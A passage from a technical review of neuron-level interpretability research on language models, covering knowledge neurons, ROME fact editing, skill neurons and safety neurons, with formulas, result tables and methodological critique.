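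Even the count of two neurons depends partly on judgement, not on the search alone. Another neuron, in layer 11, came up for 92% of the combinations with "this" and 90% of those with "that", more often than the singular neuron that Niu and colleagues kept. It also came up strongly for 3% of the combinations with "these". They sensibly excluded it after finding that suppressing it did not isolate grammatical number well.

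They also introduced a measure of localisation that does not depend on any cut-off. For each of n sentences, it treats the scores of all the neurons as one long vector, scales the vectors to length 1 and computes

R² = (σ₁² − 1)/(n − 1)

where σ₁ is the largest singular value of the matrix that the vectors form, a measure of how far they point the same way. R² is 1 if all the sentences give the same pattern of scores and 0 if the patterns have nothing in common. In BERT, sentences testing agreement scored between 0.55 and 0.67, and factual relations between 0.21 and 0.87. Both kinds of neuron also sat mostly in the top layers.

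From this, Niu and colleagues argued that facts and grammar probably depend on the same mechanism, and that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. They found the close match between grammar and facts in BERT, but not in GPT-2, where grammatical agreement scored at most 0.24 and the factual relations scored from 0.27 to 0.76. This gap may come from a difference in the tasks, because GPT-2 reads from left to right and had to predict the noun, which varies from sentence to sentence.

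The dispute over the word "knowledge" is partly about definition. All of these results are compatible with the weaker claim that certain neurons make "Dublin" more likely, but they count against the stronger claim that those neurons store the fact and the rest of the model retrieves it from them.

### Causal tracing and ROME

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) kept the idea that feed-forward layers store facts but no longer treated the single neuron as the unit of storage. Their method for locating a fact, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown __", where the right answer is "Seattle".

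In the clean run, the researchers record every internal state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors that represent the words "The Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer. In the third run, they keep the noise but restore one state, the vector for one token after one layer, to its clean value. The indirect effect of that state is

IE = P(Seattle, with noise and the restored state) − P(Seattle, with noise)

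A large effect means that the restored state carries enough information to bring the answer back.

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring the output of feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the output of attention layers recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues inferred that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve properties of a subject as soon as the model has processed its name, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the sentence.

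They tested this idea with an editing method called ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. It treats the whole second matrix of a feed-forward layer as one memory. Let k be the list of activations of all the neurons in the layer, and W the matrix that turns them into the layer's output Wk (it is V with rows and columns exchanged). To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. It records the activations at the last token of "Space Needle" and averages them over 50 random beginnings of a text. This gives the key k*.
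2. It searches for an output vector v* that makes "Paris" the likely answer while leaving the model's general description of the Space Needle much as it was.
3. It replaces W with Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*)/((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which activations tend to occur together and helps keep the change from interfering with other memories. Multiplying Ŵ by k* cancels the denominator and gives Wk* + v* − Wk* = v*, as intended.

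ROME's formula adds some multiple of the same vector Λ to every neuron's row of V, so it can alter thousands of rows in one layer, while Dai and colleagues edited about four. Meng and colleagues compared the two methods on GPT-2 XL using 7,500 records from CounterFact, their dataset of false statements to insert. They counted how often the model preferred the new answer to the true one, separately for the edited sentence and for paraphrases of it. They also counted how often it still preferred the true answer for similar subjects that the edit should not have affected.

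| GPT-2 XL | New answer preferred | New answer preferred in paraphrases | True answer kept for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge-neuron edit | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Editing a few neurons achieved almost nothing here. Dai and colleagues developed their method on BERT, so this test extends it to another architecture and doesn't contradict their success rate of 34.4%. Later results were also mixed. In an evaluation cited by Niu and colleagues, knowledge-neuron edits on two models and two datasets had success rates ranging from 1.66% to 47.86%.

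ROME seems to strongly support the broader thesis that feed-forward layers store facts, so Niu and colleagues tested whether its edits behave like changes in knowledge. A person who came to believe that the capital of Canada is Rome would also complete "Rome is the capital of __" with "Canada". They made edits of this kind in GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, then reversed the question. They counted a reversed answer as correct if the model gave it a higher probability than the original answer.

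The edits succeeded in 96% to 100% of cases, but only 23.71% to 33.64% passed the symmetry test. In a second test, the researchers changed a person's field of work and checked whether the model's choice of occupation changed to match. For example, after an edit changing the Greek thinker Anaxagoras's field from philosophy to linguistics, the model should rank "linguist" above "philosopher" as his occupation. Between 52.35% and 58.36% of the edits passed. In one illustration, an edited GPT-2 XL outputs "lawyer" as the person to see for a toothache, but still outputs "dentist" for "tooth pain".

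The synonym test is more informative than the symmetry test. If an edit really changes a fact, the change should hold when a word is replaced with a synonym, and only a little over half of these edits passed. The symmetry test is harder to pass because Rome is the capital of Italy, and the model must give up that fact too when the question is reversed. Meng and colleagues had already written that ROME's edits work in one direction and that changing both directions takes two edits. Failing the symmetry test shows that an edit does not update the model's picture of the world, but feed-forward layers may still play a part in recalling that Ottawa is the capital of Canada.

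### Where a fact is and where editing works

If editing certain neurons or layers changes a fact, that also seems to be evidence that the fact was stored there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this reasoning for layers, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. For each fact, they measured how strongly causal tracing pointed to a given layer and how well ROME worked at that layer.

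Their main measure of success was the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before)/(1 − p_before)

If an edit raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.99, the score is 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99. If causal tracing identified the best place to edit, scores would be higher where the tracing effect was stronger. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, and close to zero in most other layers.

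Hase and colleagues then found that the choice of which layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Many facts had their strongest tracing effect outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for editing, but editing layers in that range still worked.

One weakness of this experiment is that ROME almost always succeeds. Its average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for causal tracing to explain. But the same result held when Hase and colleagues used other editing methods, and when they changed the goal from inserting a false answer to erasing the true one or making it more likely. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added the most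 when the edit had to work on the same kind of noisy input that causal tracing uses, a task with no practical purpose.

The likely explanation is that an edit to what one layer adds to the residual stream can outweigh information from other layers. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers *could* store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Causal tracing may then correctly locate the information, even if edits work best at a different layer.

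The study concerns whole layers, but its objection also applies to neurons, and it names Dai and colleagues among those who had checked a location by editing it. Their comparison with random neurons showed that the choice of neurons mattered, but not that the four they found were the only or best ones for changing the answer.

The two critical studies disagree about how to respond to this. Hase and colleagues concluded that better understanding how a model works may not always help people change its behaviour. Niu and colleagues objected that this understanding was too narrow because it covered only feed-forward layers. They expect that studying the whole chain of components that produces an answer, including attention, will give better control.

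### Different wordings, different neurons

The original search assumed that a fact's neurons recur when the wording changes, so it filtered out any that did not as mistakes. Chen, Cao and colleagues left out this filter in *Knowledge Localization* (2024, revised 2025) and measured how much the sets of neurons for different wordings overlap. They studied GPT-2, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B on facts from ParaRel.

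Their consistency score for a fact is

CS = (neurons found for more than one wording)/(neurons found for any wording)

Suppose three wordings of the question about Ireland's capital lead to the neurons {A, B}, {A, C} and {D, E}. Five neurons appear and only A appears more than once, so the score is 1/5 = 0.2. This definition is lenient, and a stricter one that counted only neurons found for every wording would give a score of 0.

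Chen and colleagues called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a threshold. They repeated the analysis with three versions of the search, and all three classified the same 77% of facts as inconsistent in LLaMA3-8B, 55% in LLaMA2-7B and 42% in GPT-2. With the original method in LLaMA3-8B, the inconsistent facts averaged a score of 0.03. Even the consistent facts averaged only 0.16, so the search found about five out of six of their neurons for only one wording.

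The exact percentage depends on the threshold. Setting it automatically instead gave 70% for LLaMA3-8B and 53% for GPT-2. The agreement between the three methods adds only limited support, because all are variants of integrated gradients and could share the same faults. The paper also reports a highly significant difference in scores between consistent and inconsistent facts, but splitting any collection into high and low scorers would produce such a difference, so the low averages are much better evidence than the significance test.

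The differences between the sets of neurons found for different wordings of a fact are at least partly real. Chen and colleagues suppressed and amplified the neurons found for a given wording, and did the same with neurons found for other wordings. For inconsistent facts, the neurons from other wordings affected the answer considerably less, and those common to all the other wordings had an especially small effect. If the search picked a few neurons more or less at random from a large number of equally useful ones, neurons from other wordings should have affected the answer about as much as the wording's own.

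The researchers tried to erase inconsistent facts from LLaMA3-8B by taking the neurons found for one wording of each fact and setting the corresponding weights to zero. On a scale from 0 to 1, the erasure scored 0.34 on that wording and only 0.04 on the others. An engineer who tested such an erasure with only the original question could easily believe that the fact was gone, even though the model could still recall it when the question was reworded.

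Erasing the neurons for all the wordings together raised the score on rewordings to 0.40. But the score for leaving unrelated questions alone fell from 0.90 to 0.50, and perplexity on ordinary text rose by 105%. In GPT-2, perplexity rose by 202%. For consistent facts in LLaMA3-8B, where the sets of neurons overlap more, it rose by 18%.

These perplexity figures come from samples of only five passages each. Erasing an equally large random set of neurons would help show whether part of the damage comes simply from the number removed. Either way, combining the sets did not provide a way to delete the fact with little damage.

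### Amending the thesis

Despite these results, Chen and colleagues kept the idea of knowledge neurons. They proposed that the neurons belong to a *query*, a particular way of asking for a fact, and called this view query localization. On this view, the older assumption that a fact has one fixed set of neurons is a simplification that fits some facts better than others.

The second part of their proposal concerns attention, which the original search left out. They looked for positions in the text that receive unusually high attention and reduced the attention paid to them. The activations of the query's own knowledge neurons fell noticeably, as did the probability of the right answer, while the activations of randomly chosen neurons and of neurons tied to other wordings changed little. On this account, attention determines which neurons take part in answering a given question.

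They also used the idea to choose better neurons for editing. Their new score rises with a neuron's average attribution over all the wordings and falls as its attribution varies more between them. The table gives the results of erasing inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8B. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better except for perplexity.

| Neurons erased | Original wording | Other wordings | Unrelated questions | Rise in perplexity |
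|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those found for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Those found for any wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Those with a high and steady score | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

The last row is a clear improvement, but it complicates the theory. Choosing neurons that score well across wordings is a softer version of the filter that Dai and colleagues used in 2021. If using these neurons to erase a fact also erases it under other wordings, with little damage, then even inconsistent facts have some neurons in common between their wordings. "Tied to the query and not to the fact" is therefore too strong a description. It is more accurate to say that the overlap is small and that a search based on a single wording mostly misses it.

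In *One Mind, Many Tongues*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that support the same fact in seven languages, using 7,849 facts and more than 170,000 questions. They argued that an earlier search of this kind gave highly uncertain results because it used one question per language. Their own method accounts for variation between wordings and languages.

Cao and colleagues also criticised the use of zero as the starting point for integrated gradients, because a neuron can carry information even when its activation is zero. They instead used the values computed after replacing words in the question with a token that has no specific meaning. Suppressing or amplifying the neurons they selected noticeably changed how the model expressed the corresponding facts in the various languages. Agreement between languages is a harder test than agreement between English paraphrases because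 most of the words change, although many names look alike across languages.

Sato and Takagi (2025), in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, extended the method to objects in pictures, using a model that describes images. They digitally removed an object from a picture, selected the neurons whose activations changed, and narrowed the selection using gradients. When they added noise to the neurons selected for a bear on a rocky ledge, the model described a large, dark-haired man standing there. The study used 90 images and does not settle the dispute about facts in text.

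Some of the criticism applies more to how others interpreted knowledge neurons than to the original paper. Dai and colleagues called their work preliminary and the editing experiments a proof of concept. They acknowledged that they had tested only single-word answers to fill-in-the-blank questions, and left open how knowledge neurons interact and whether a model can use the stored facts in reasoning. Later studies have supported their main result, that a few selected neurons shift the probability of an answer. The assumption that the same neurons matter when a question is reworded has held up much less well. The 2021 search procedure relied on this assumption to find the neurons, so its results could not contradict it.

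## Skill neurons (2022)

The work on knowledge neurons concerned single facts, but Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) claimed in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* that single feed-forward neurons encode whole abilities, such as judging whether a review is favourable. They called such neurons "skill neurons". They studied RoBERTa-base, a fill-in-the-blank model with 36,864 feed-forward neurons and the same size and layout as Dai and colleagues' BERT.

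The paper used seven English tasks. Three were about sentiment: SST-2 (the two-way version of SST), IMDB and a set of tweets. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In QNLI, it decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. In AG News and DBpedia, it classifies text by topic.

### Scoring a neuron with a tuned prompt

RoBERTa has to be adapted before it can classify reviews, and prompt tuning does this without changing the model. Wang and colleagues placed 127 extra vectors, called soft prompt tokens, in front of the text. They trained only these vectors, until the model filled a blank with the right label, such as "Positive" or "Negative". They then recorded neurons' activations at the prompt tokens, where attention means an activation can depend on the whole text. Averaging activations over the words of the text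 or taking the maximum, as earlier studies had done, revealed hardly any highly predictive neurons.

For each neuron and prompt token, they computed the average activation over the training texts. They then treated the neuron as a classifier that guesses "positive" whenever its activation is above this average, and measured its accuracy, Acc, on separate validation texts. The neuron's predictivity at that token is

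Pred = max(Acc, 1 − Acc)

If the guess is right for only 80 of 1,000 reviews, Acc is 8% and the predictivity is 92%, because reversing every guess would make 920 right. Wang and colleagues took each neuron's highest predictivity over the 127 tokens, averaged it over five separately tuned prompts, and ranked all the neurons by the result. They split each three-label task into two yes-or-no questions, took the top neuron for each question, and trained a logistic regression on the two activations.

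| Accuracy (%) | Whole model, tuned prompt | Top neuron, tuned prompt | Top neuron, random prompt | Top neuron, untrained model | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 78.1 | 52.8 | 89.3 |
| IMDB | 91.6 | 92.0 | 76.7 | 58.0 | 87.6 |
| Tweets (two neurons) | 70.0 | 56.0 | 48.2 | 48.3 | 69.0 |
| MNLI (two neurons) | 76.8 | 74.7 | 39.8 | 32.2 | 70.0 |
| QNLI | 85.7 | 86.0 | 69.5 | 54.3 | 81.0 |
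| AG News | 98.8 | 98.9 | 96.0 | 62.7 | 99.8 |
| DBpedia | 99.7 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 60.9 | 99.0 |

On six of the seven tasks, one or two neurons came within about two points of the whole model's accuracy. On IMDB, the top neuron was almost exactly as accurate as the 2017 sentiment neuron. Wang and colleagues described the results as comparable to prompt tuning on every task, but on tweets the two neurons fell 14 points short. The topic results are less impressive than they look, because the researchers kept only two easily separated topics from each dataset, such as business and sports.

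They also measured each neuron's accuracy on the same validation texts they had used to rank it, which favours neurons that scored well by chance. But chance can't explain a score of 91.6%. The search covered about 4.7 million combinations of neuron and prompt token. If their predictions were all random, the best combination would be right on only about 52% of SST-2's 13,470 validation sentences. The same search in an untrained model found a score close to that.

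### Noise, related tasks and pruning

To test whether the neurons influence the model's predictions, Wang and colleagues added random noise to the activations of more and more neurons, starting with the most predictive. On all seven tasks, the model's accuracy fell much further than when they disturbed neurons in random order. This is evidence about sets of neurons, and it does not show that the neuron with 92% accuracy has a noticeable effect of its own.

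They then compared tasks and found that the neuron rankings for two sentiment tasks were more similar than those for a sentiment task and a topic task. Adding noise to the top neurons for SST-2 or IMDB also damaged performance on tweets much more than adding noise to the top neurons for other types of task. This control is stricter than using random neurons, because the comparison neurons are also important, but for other tasks. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, cite such overlap checks as validation that later claims should include.

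In the upper nine layers of the pruned model in the table, the researchers kept only the top 2% of neurons active and fixed the others at their average activations. This removed a third of the model's parameters and made it 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast, while accuracy fell by at most 6.8 points. This suggests that a small set of neurons is nearly sufficient when the lower three layers stay intact. However, the researchers retuned the prompts for the pruned model and didn't try keeping a random 2%, so it is unclear how much the choice of neurons mattered.

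"Skill" is also a stronger word than these experiments justify. If earlier layers have already worked out the sentiment of a review, a later neuron that only carries the result will still be predictive and specific to the task, and disturbing it will hurt performance. Wang and colleagues ruled out a narrower explanation, that the neuron only prepares a particular label word. When they replaced the labels with random words, the neuron rankings for different words still had an average correlation of 0.87.

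### Where the neurons come from

Prompt tuning leaves every neuron's weights unchanged, but it could create an input that makes an otherwise unremarkable neuron predictive. The random prompts in the table test this possibility because they involve no tuning. With them, the top neuron for SST-2 still reached 78.1%, and a handwritten prompt raised this to 83.3%. The untrained model reached only 52.8%, so most of this ability comes from pretraining (the original training on large amounts of text).

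Tweets are again the exception, since the trained and untrained models scored nearly the same with random prompts. The evidence is good for the other tasks. Wang and colleagues also adapted RoBERTa with two other methods that leave the neurons' weights fixed. One adds small new layers, and the other adjusts only constants. Disturbing the neurons they had found through prompt tuning again hurt performance more than disturbing random ones.

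### T5 and adversarial text

Ackermann and Ohmer (2023), in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, repeated the search on RoBERTa-base and extended it to T5-base. They searched only T5's encoder, which reads the input, and not its decoder, which writes the output. They set activations to zero instead of adding noise, because T5's activations are much larger and the same noise would have disturbed it less.

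Both models had a few highly predictive neurons for each task, mostly in the upper layers. Similar tasks again had similar neuron rankings. Suppressing the top 1% to 15% of neurons lowered accuracy much more than suppressing random ones. The random control is weaker for T5 because many of its neurons are already inactive, so suppressing them changes nothing.

Ackermann and Ohmer next used adversarial texts, which are altered with typos, synonyms or distracting additions so that models misclassify them even though the meaning is the same. In QQP, one of the three tasks, the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing.

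| Accuracy (%) | RoBERTa, normal | RoBERTa, adversarial | T5, normal | T5, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 87.1 | 37.2 | 88.7 | 59.2 |
| QNLI | 90.4 | 45.1 | 92.4 | 60.1 |
| SST-2 | 98.7 | 45.3 | 94.0 | 45.4 |

T5's neurons ranked similarly by predictivity on normal and adversarial texts, with a rank correlation of 0.57 to 0.84. For RoBERTa, the correlation was only −0.01 to 0.07. Suppressing the neurons found on normal texts also hurt T5's performance on adversarial QQP and QNLI more than suppressing random neurons did. In RoBERTa, it did no more damage than random suppression, and sometimes less. Skill neurons can therefore be stable across prompts and related tasks but still lose their predictivity when someone alters the text to fool the model.

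Ackermann and Ohmer cautiously suggested that T5 may be more robust because it keeps using the same skill neurons. Their experiment can't establish this. The adversarial texts came from attacks on models based on BERT and RoBERTa, so RoBERTa was bound to do badly, and its errors could have changed the ranking of its neurons. A neuron that only encoded RoBERTa's answer would match the true label on 45% of the adversarial QNLI texts, so its predictivity would be only 55%.

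The difference in robustness is also smaller than it first appears. T5 scored 59.2% on adversarial QQP, which is what a model would get by always choosing the more common label (59% of the data). On adversarial SST-2, T5 did as badly as RoBERTa even though its ranking held up, so a stable ranking is not enough to protect a model. To test directly whether changes in the skill neurons cause the errors, researchers could restore RoBERTa's skill neurons to their normal activations on adversarial texts and check whether the right answers return.

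### Generative models and changing definitions

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, applied the activation-based approach to four generative models with three to eight billion parameters. They used written instructions instead of tuned prompts, and their classifiers could combine several neurons. In all 24 combinations of model and task, the neurons' activations gave more accurate answers than the model itself, though sometimes by a tiny margin.

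The widest gap was in recognising paraphrases, where Llama 3.1's answers were right 50.0% of the time, no better than guessing, while the classifier reached 86.0%. This confirms that informative neurons exist in larger models. It also shows that a classifier can detect information in a model that the model's own answers don't reflect.

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga then ranked neurons by a different score: how strongly a change in a neuron's activation would alter the probability of each answer. They divided all 352,256 neurons of Llama 2-7B into small groups by rank and built a classifier from each group. Accuracy declined only gradually down the ranking, and even the lowest groups beat random guessing. They concluded that many neurons are interchangeable as indicators of a skill. But their score partly guarantees this result, because the gradient of an answer's probability contains that probability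 as a factor. Even a neuron with no connection to the task can therefore reveal which answer the model favours.

Three members of the original team broadened the definition in another way. In *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons in a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model whose activations correlated with any chosen measurement, such as the model's error on each question. In multiple-choice arithmetic, they found a neuron that responded differently to multiplications that can be solved from the last digit alone. For example, 56510 × 52373 can be solved this way if only one of the listed answers ends in 0.

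They had not labelled this shortcut in advance, so the method can discover things that a search for a known concept would miss. But they report only correlations and leave influence to future work, and a neuron can correlate with a concept without influencing the model's behaviour. In the *CRANE* study, cited in *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026), intervening on neurons chosen for their preference for one language had almost no language-specific effect.

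Other studies define task neurons by their influence from the start. In *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, Leng and Xiong (2024) selected them by gradients and tested them by deactivation and further training. In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) also separated neurons that help a model answer correctly from "bad" neurons that push it towards wrong answers. A bad neuron differs from one with a negative correlation, which the 2022 score allowed, because a neuron that is less active for positive reviews can still help the model classify them.

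Li's team scored neurons with integrated gradients, the method behind knowledge neurons, but measured the right answer's probability relative to the three wrong options. They asked each question three times, with the options in a different order each time, to filter out lucky guesses. For each task, they used only five examples to select 100 good and 100 bad neurons, then tested them on 100 other questions. By changing 100 neurons in total, they could lower performance by suppressing good neurons and doubling bad ones, or raise it by doing the reverse.

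In LLaMA 2-7B, the harmful intervention reduced accuracy from 60% to about 28% on recognising types of names, from 43% to 28% on identifying phrases, from 56% to 28% on commonsense questions, and from 56% to 19% on sentiment. The helpful intervention raised accuracy by an average of 16.7% of its original value. Intervening on random neurons had almost no effect. Li and colleagues report the best of 11 mixtures of good and bad neurons, which somewhat exaggerates the effects, but the difference from random neurons is far too large for that selection to explain.

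It is less clear whether the damage is specific to a task. Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so a model that had lost the ability to choose a lettered option would score about as badly as one that had lost each skill. Li and colleagues also intervened on 100 neurons that their search had found for more than one task. In LLaMA 2-7B, this lowered accuracy by an average of 38.5%, compared with 51.4% for the sets chosen for each task. In Baichuan 2-7B, intervening on the shared neurons lowered accuracy nearly as much as intervening on the task-specific sets (53.0% and 54.2%).

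After the researchers excluded the shared neurons, the rest mainly affected their own task. In one experiment, neurons that improved commonsense answers worsened sentiment classification, and vice versa. The study therefore supports the existence of selective neurons, but as sets with mixed roles rather than one neuron per skill.

### Why the claim met less opposition

Skill neurons have drawn few direct critiques, unlike knowledge neurons, which drew several. One reason is that the claim was narrower. Wang and colleagues limited their conclusions to one model and to classification in English. They didn't say that an engineer could rewrite a skill by editing a handful of neurons. Nor did they say that the top neuron was the only good predictor, so finding others, as Donnelly and Roegiest did for sentiment, would not contradict them.

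A skill may also be easier to locate than a fact. In *Capability Localization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that methods for locating single facts fail, but that neurons for a capability can be found by using many examples of the same type. They report a neuron overlap of 96.42% on school mathematics problems. Some of this stability comes from averaging, since a score based on many examples varies less than one based on a single question, whatever the score measures. Averaging makes a failed replication less likely, but it doesn't show that the neurons perform the skill.

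The direct comparison of tasks probably helped too, because it addressed in advance the objection that the neurons were important for everything, as many of those in Baichuan 2-7B seem to be.

But the lack of opposition is weak evidence for the claim, because so few people have retested it. Ackermann and Ohmer came closest to a retest, using the original model and one other small model. Most later studies selected neurons differently, and Li and colleagues compared their method with knowledge neurons but not with the 2022 predictivity score. None of these studies tested the influence of a single skill neuron. Even the smallest set that Ackermann and Ohmer suppressed was 1% of the neurons, or about 370 in RoBERTa.

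## Safety neurons (2024)

Safety is harder to tie to a particular word than a fact or a skill, because a safe reply to a harmful request can be a short refusal, a warning or a harmless alternative. In June 2024, Chen, Wang and colleagues, a team that included three of the researchers behind skill neurons, nonetheless claimed to have located the neurons responsible for it. They reported in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* that intervening on about 5% of a model's feed-forward neurons restores about 90% of its safety performance.

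Earlier searches could rely on a single answer word, but the safety of a reply depends on many words. Chen and colleagues therefore compared a model before and after safety training, over whole replies.

### Measuring what safety training changed

The study used versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma with about seven billion parameters each. The researchers first trained each model on ordinary conversations so that it would follow instructions. They then made it safer with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of replies and makes the preferred one (here, the less harmful one) more likely relative to the other.

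In both stages, training adjusted only one number per feed-forward neuron, a factor that multiplies its activation. Each neuron kept its key and value, so the researchers could directly compare its activations before and after safety training. The attention layers' weights also stayed fixed, so the search could not have found safety neurons there.

Chen and colleagues had the earlier model reply to 200 prompts, ran both models over those replies, and recorded every neuron's activation at each token. If each model had processed its own reply, the activations could have differed simply because the words did. A neuron's change score is

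S = √(Σ(a_before − a_after)² / N)

where the sum covers all N tokens, about 40,000 in total. Suppose a neuron's activations differ by 0.03, −0.04, 0.05 and 0 on four tokens. The squares add up to 0.005, a quarter of that is 0.00125, and the square root is about 0.035. In all three models, this was roughly the lowest score among the neurons that the team called safety neurons.

The score ignores the direction of the change and requires no labels for harmful and harmless text. A high score means safety training strongly changed a neuron's activation, but it doesn't show that the neuron responds to danger. The researchers checked which words the top neurons' values promote in Llama 2 and found patterns such as food words, conjunctions and closing brackets, but nothing related to safety.

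To test the chosen neurons' influence, they copied those neurons' activations from the safer model into the less safe one while it wrote a reply. Before each new token, they ran the safer model on the text so far to get the activations to copy. A separate model then scored each reply, with lower scores meaning safer replies.

### Twenty thousand neurons

The replies became gradually safer as Chen and colleagues copied more neurons, starting with those that had the highest change scores. They reported that copying about 20,000 neurons gave the instruction-trained models over 90% of the safety of the fully trained ones. Those neurons make up 5.7% of the feed-forward neurons in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, the 2025 conference version of the study, also gives the figures of 5% of neurons and 90% of safety.

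The "over 90%" figure depends on how one measures recovery. On the main test set, Gemma's cost score was −8.2 before copying, −12.6 with it and −13.6 after full safety training. Copying brought the score from 60% to 93% of its final value. As a share of the improvement from safety training, copying recovered 81% in Gemma, 97% in Mistral and 102% in Llama 2. The median share across all three models and four test sets was 81%. The effect is large by either measure, but copying recovers over 90% of the improvement only in the better cases.

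Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer had no effect. This was almost inevitable, because all the neurons outside the selected set had change scores below about 0.035, so copying them inserted almost the same activations that were already there. The more informative result is that roughly one in twenty feed-forward neurons accounted for most of the effect, when training could have adjusted all of them by a similar amount.

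The selection was also stable, with more than 95% overlap between the sets from five repetitions of the training with different random seeds. However, each repetition started from the same pretrained model, so the result shows that safety training keeps altering the same neurons in that model, but not that a separately pretrained model would have counterparts to them.

Twenty thousand neurons are a small share of the model, but they average 625 per layer in Llama 2 and are almost 5,000 times as many as the four or so that Dai and colleagues assigned to a fact. This claim about sparsity is therefore much weaker than a claim about a single neuron.

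Evidence on toxic language also counts against the idea that safety depends on only a very small set of neurons. *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, a 2024 workshop paper, attributes only 31.8% of DPO's reduction in toxicity to the model's most toxic feed-forward neurons. An earlier explanation held that DPO makes a model less toxic by dampening those neurons.

The safety neurons predicted harmful replies moderately well. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of 1,500 of them at the end of the prompt to predict whether the coming reply would be harmful. It was right 79.4% of the time on average across four test sets not used in training. Safety neurons predicted harm better than random neurons on average, but their advantage was greatest when the classifier used few neurons, which suggests that many other neurons carry some of the same information.

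### The overlap with helpfulness

Chen and colleagues repeated the search after training models to be helpful instead of harmless. About 15,000 of the 20,000 neurons in each set came up in both searches. Two random sets of that size in Llama 2 would share about 1,100.

Safety and helpfulness required different activations from these shared neurons. When the researchers copied the activations from the safety-trained Llama 2 into the helpfulness-trained one, the latter's cost score improved by 12.9 points, but its helpfulness score fell by 3.5. The reverse copy had the opposite effects, and Mistral and Gemma showed the same pattern. Chen and colleagues suggested that this explains the "alignment tax", the loss of helpfulness that often comes with safety training.

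Alternatively, the change score may mostly pick out neurons that DPO alters whatever its goal. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because training on reasoning or information extraction produced a quite different ranking of neurons in Llama 2. The shared neurons may be polysemantic, but safety and helpfulness are also closely related, since both affect whether a model does what a user asks.

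The team acknowledged three limits. Copying activations requires a model that is already safe. Developers often adjust all of a model's weights in safety training, and how this affects safety neurons was unknown. Finally, the study identified which neurons affect safety but not how they do it.

### One name for different sets

Other researchers have since used the name "safety neurons" for sets of neurons they selected in other ways. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, studied chat models that had already had safety training. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) compares languages. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, also compare languages, but in models that take images as well as text. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026),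 in *From Detection to Refusal*, looked for the components that produce refusals.

| Study | Where the neurons are | Why they count as safety neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Feed-forward layers | Safety training changed their activations most |
| Zhao and colleagues | Attention and feed-forward layers | They strongly affect a layer's output for every harmful request in a collection |
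| *Who Transfers Safety?* | Attention layers | They stand out on harmful requests but not on normal ones |
| Shi and colleagues | Feed-forward layers | They contribute strongly to a layer's output on harmful requests but not on harmless ones |
| Chu and colleagues | Feed-forward layers | They push the residual stream in the direction associated with refusal |

Some of these sets cannot overlap, since a neuron in an attention layer is never also in a feed-forward layer. Zhao and colleagues count any row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron. In the chat version of Llama 2, 77% of their safety neurons were in attention layers, so at most 23% could also be selected by Chen's method, which considers only feed-forward neurons. Zhao's team suggested that most were in attention layers because recognising a threat depends more on understanding the request, which they associate with attention,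 than on recalling knowledge.

The sizes are also hard to compare. Zhao and colleagues presented their figure of less than 1% as an advance on Chen's 5%, but their figure is a share of all the model's parameters, while Chen's is a share of its feed-forward neurons.

The studies also differ on whether languages share safety neurons. Zhao and colleagues compared five languages, found overlaps typically below 30%, and concluded that safety does not transfer between languages. Shi and colleagues found overlaps of about 55% to 60% among French, Spanish and German, and 30% to 40% between Chinese and the Indo-European languages. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, strengthening the neurons shared between languages made the model's defences more consistent across those languages.

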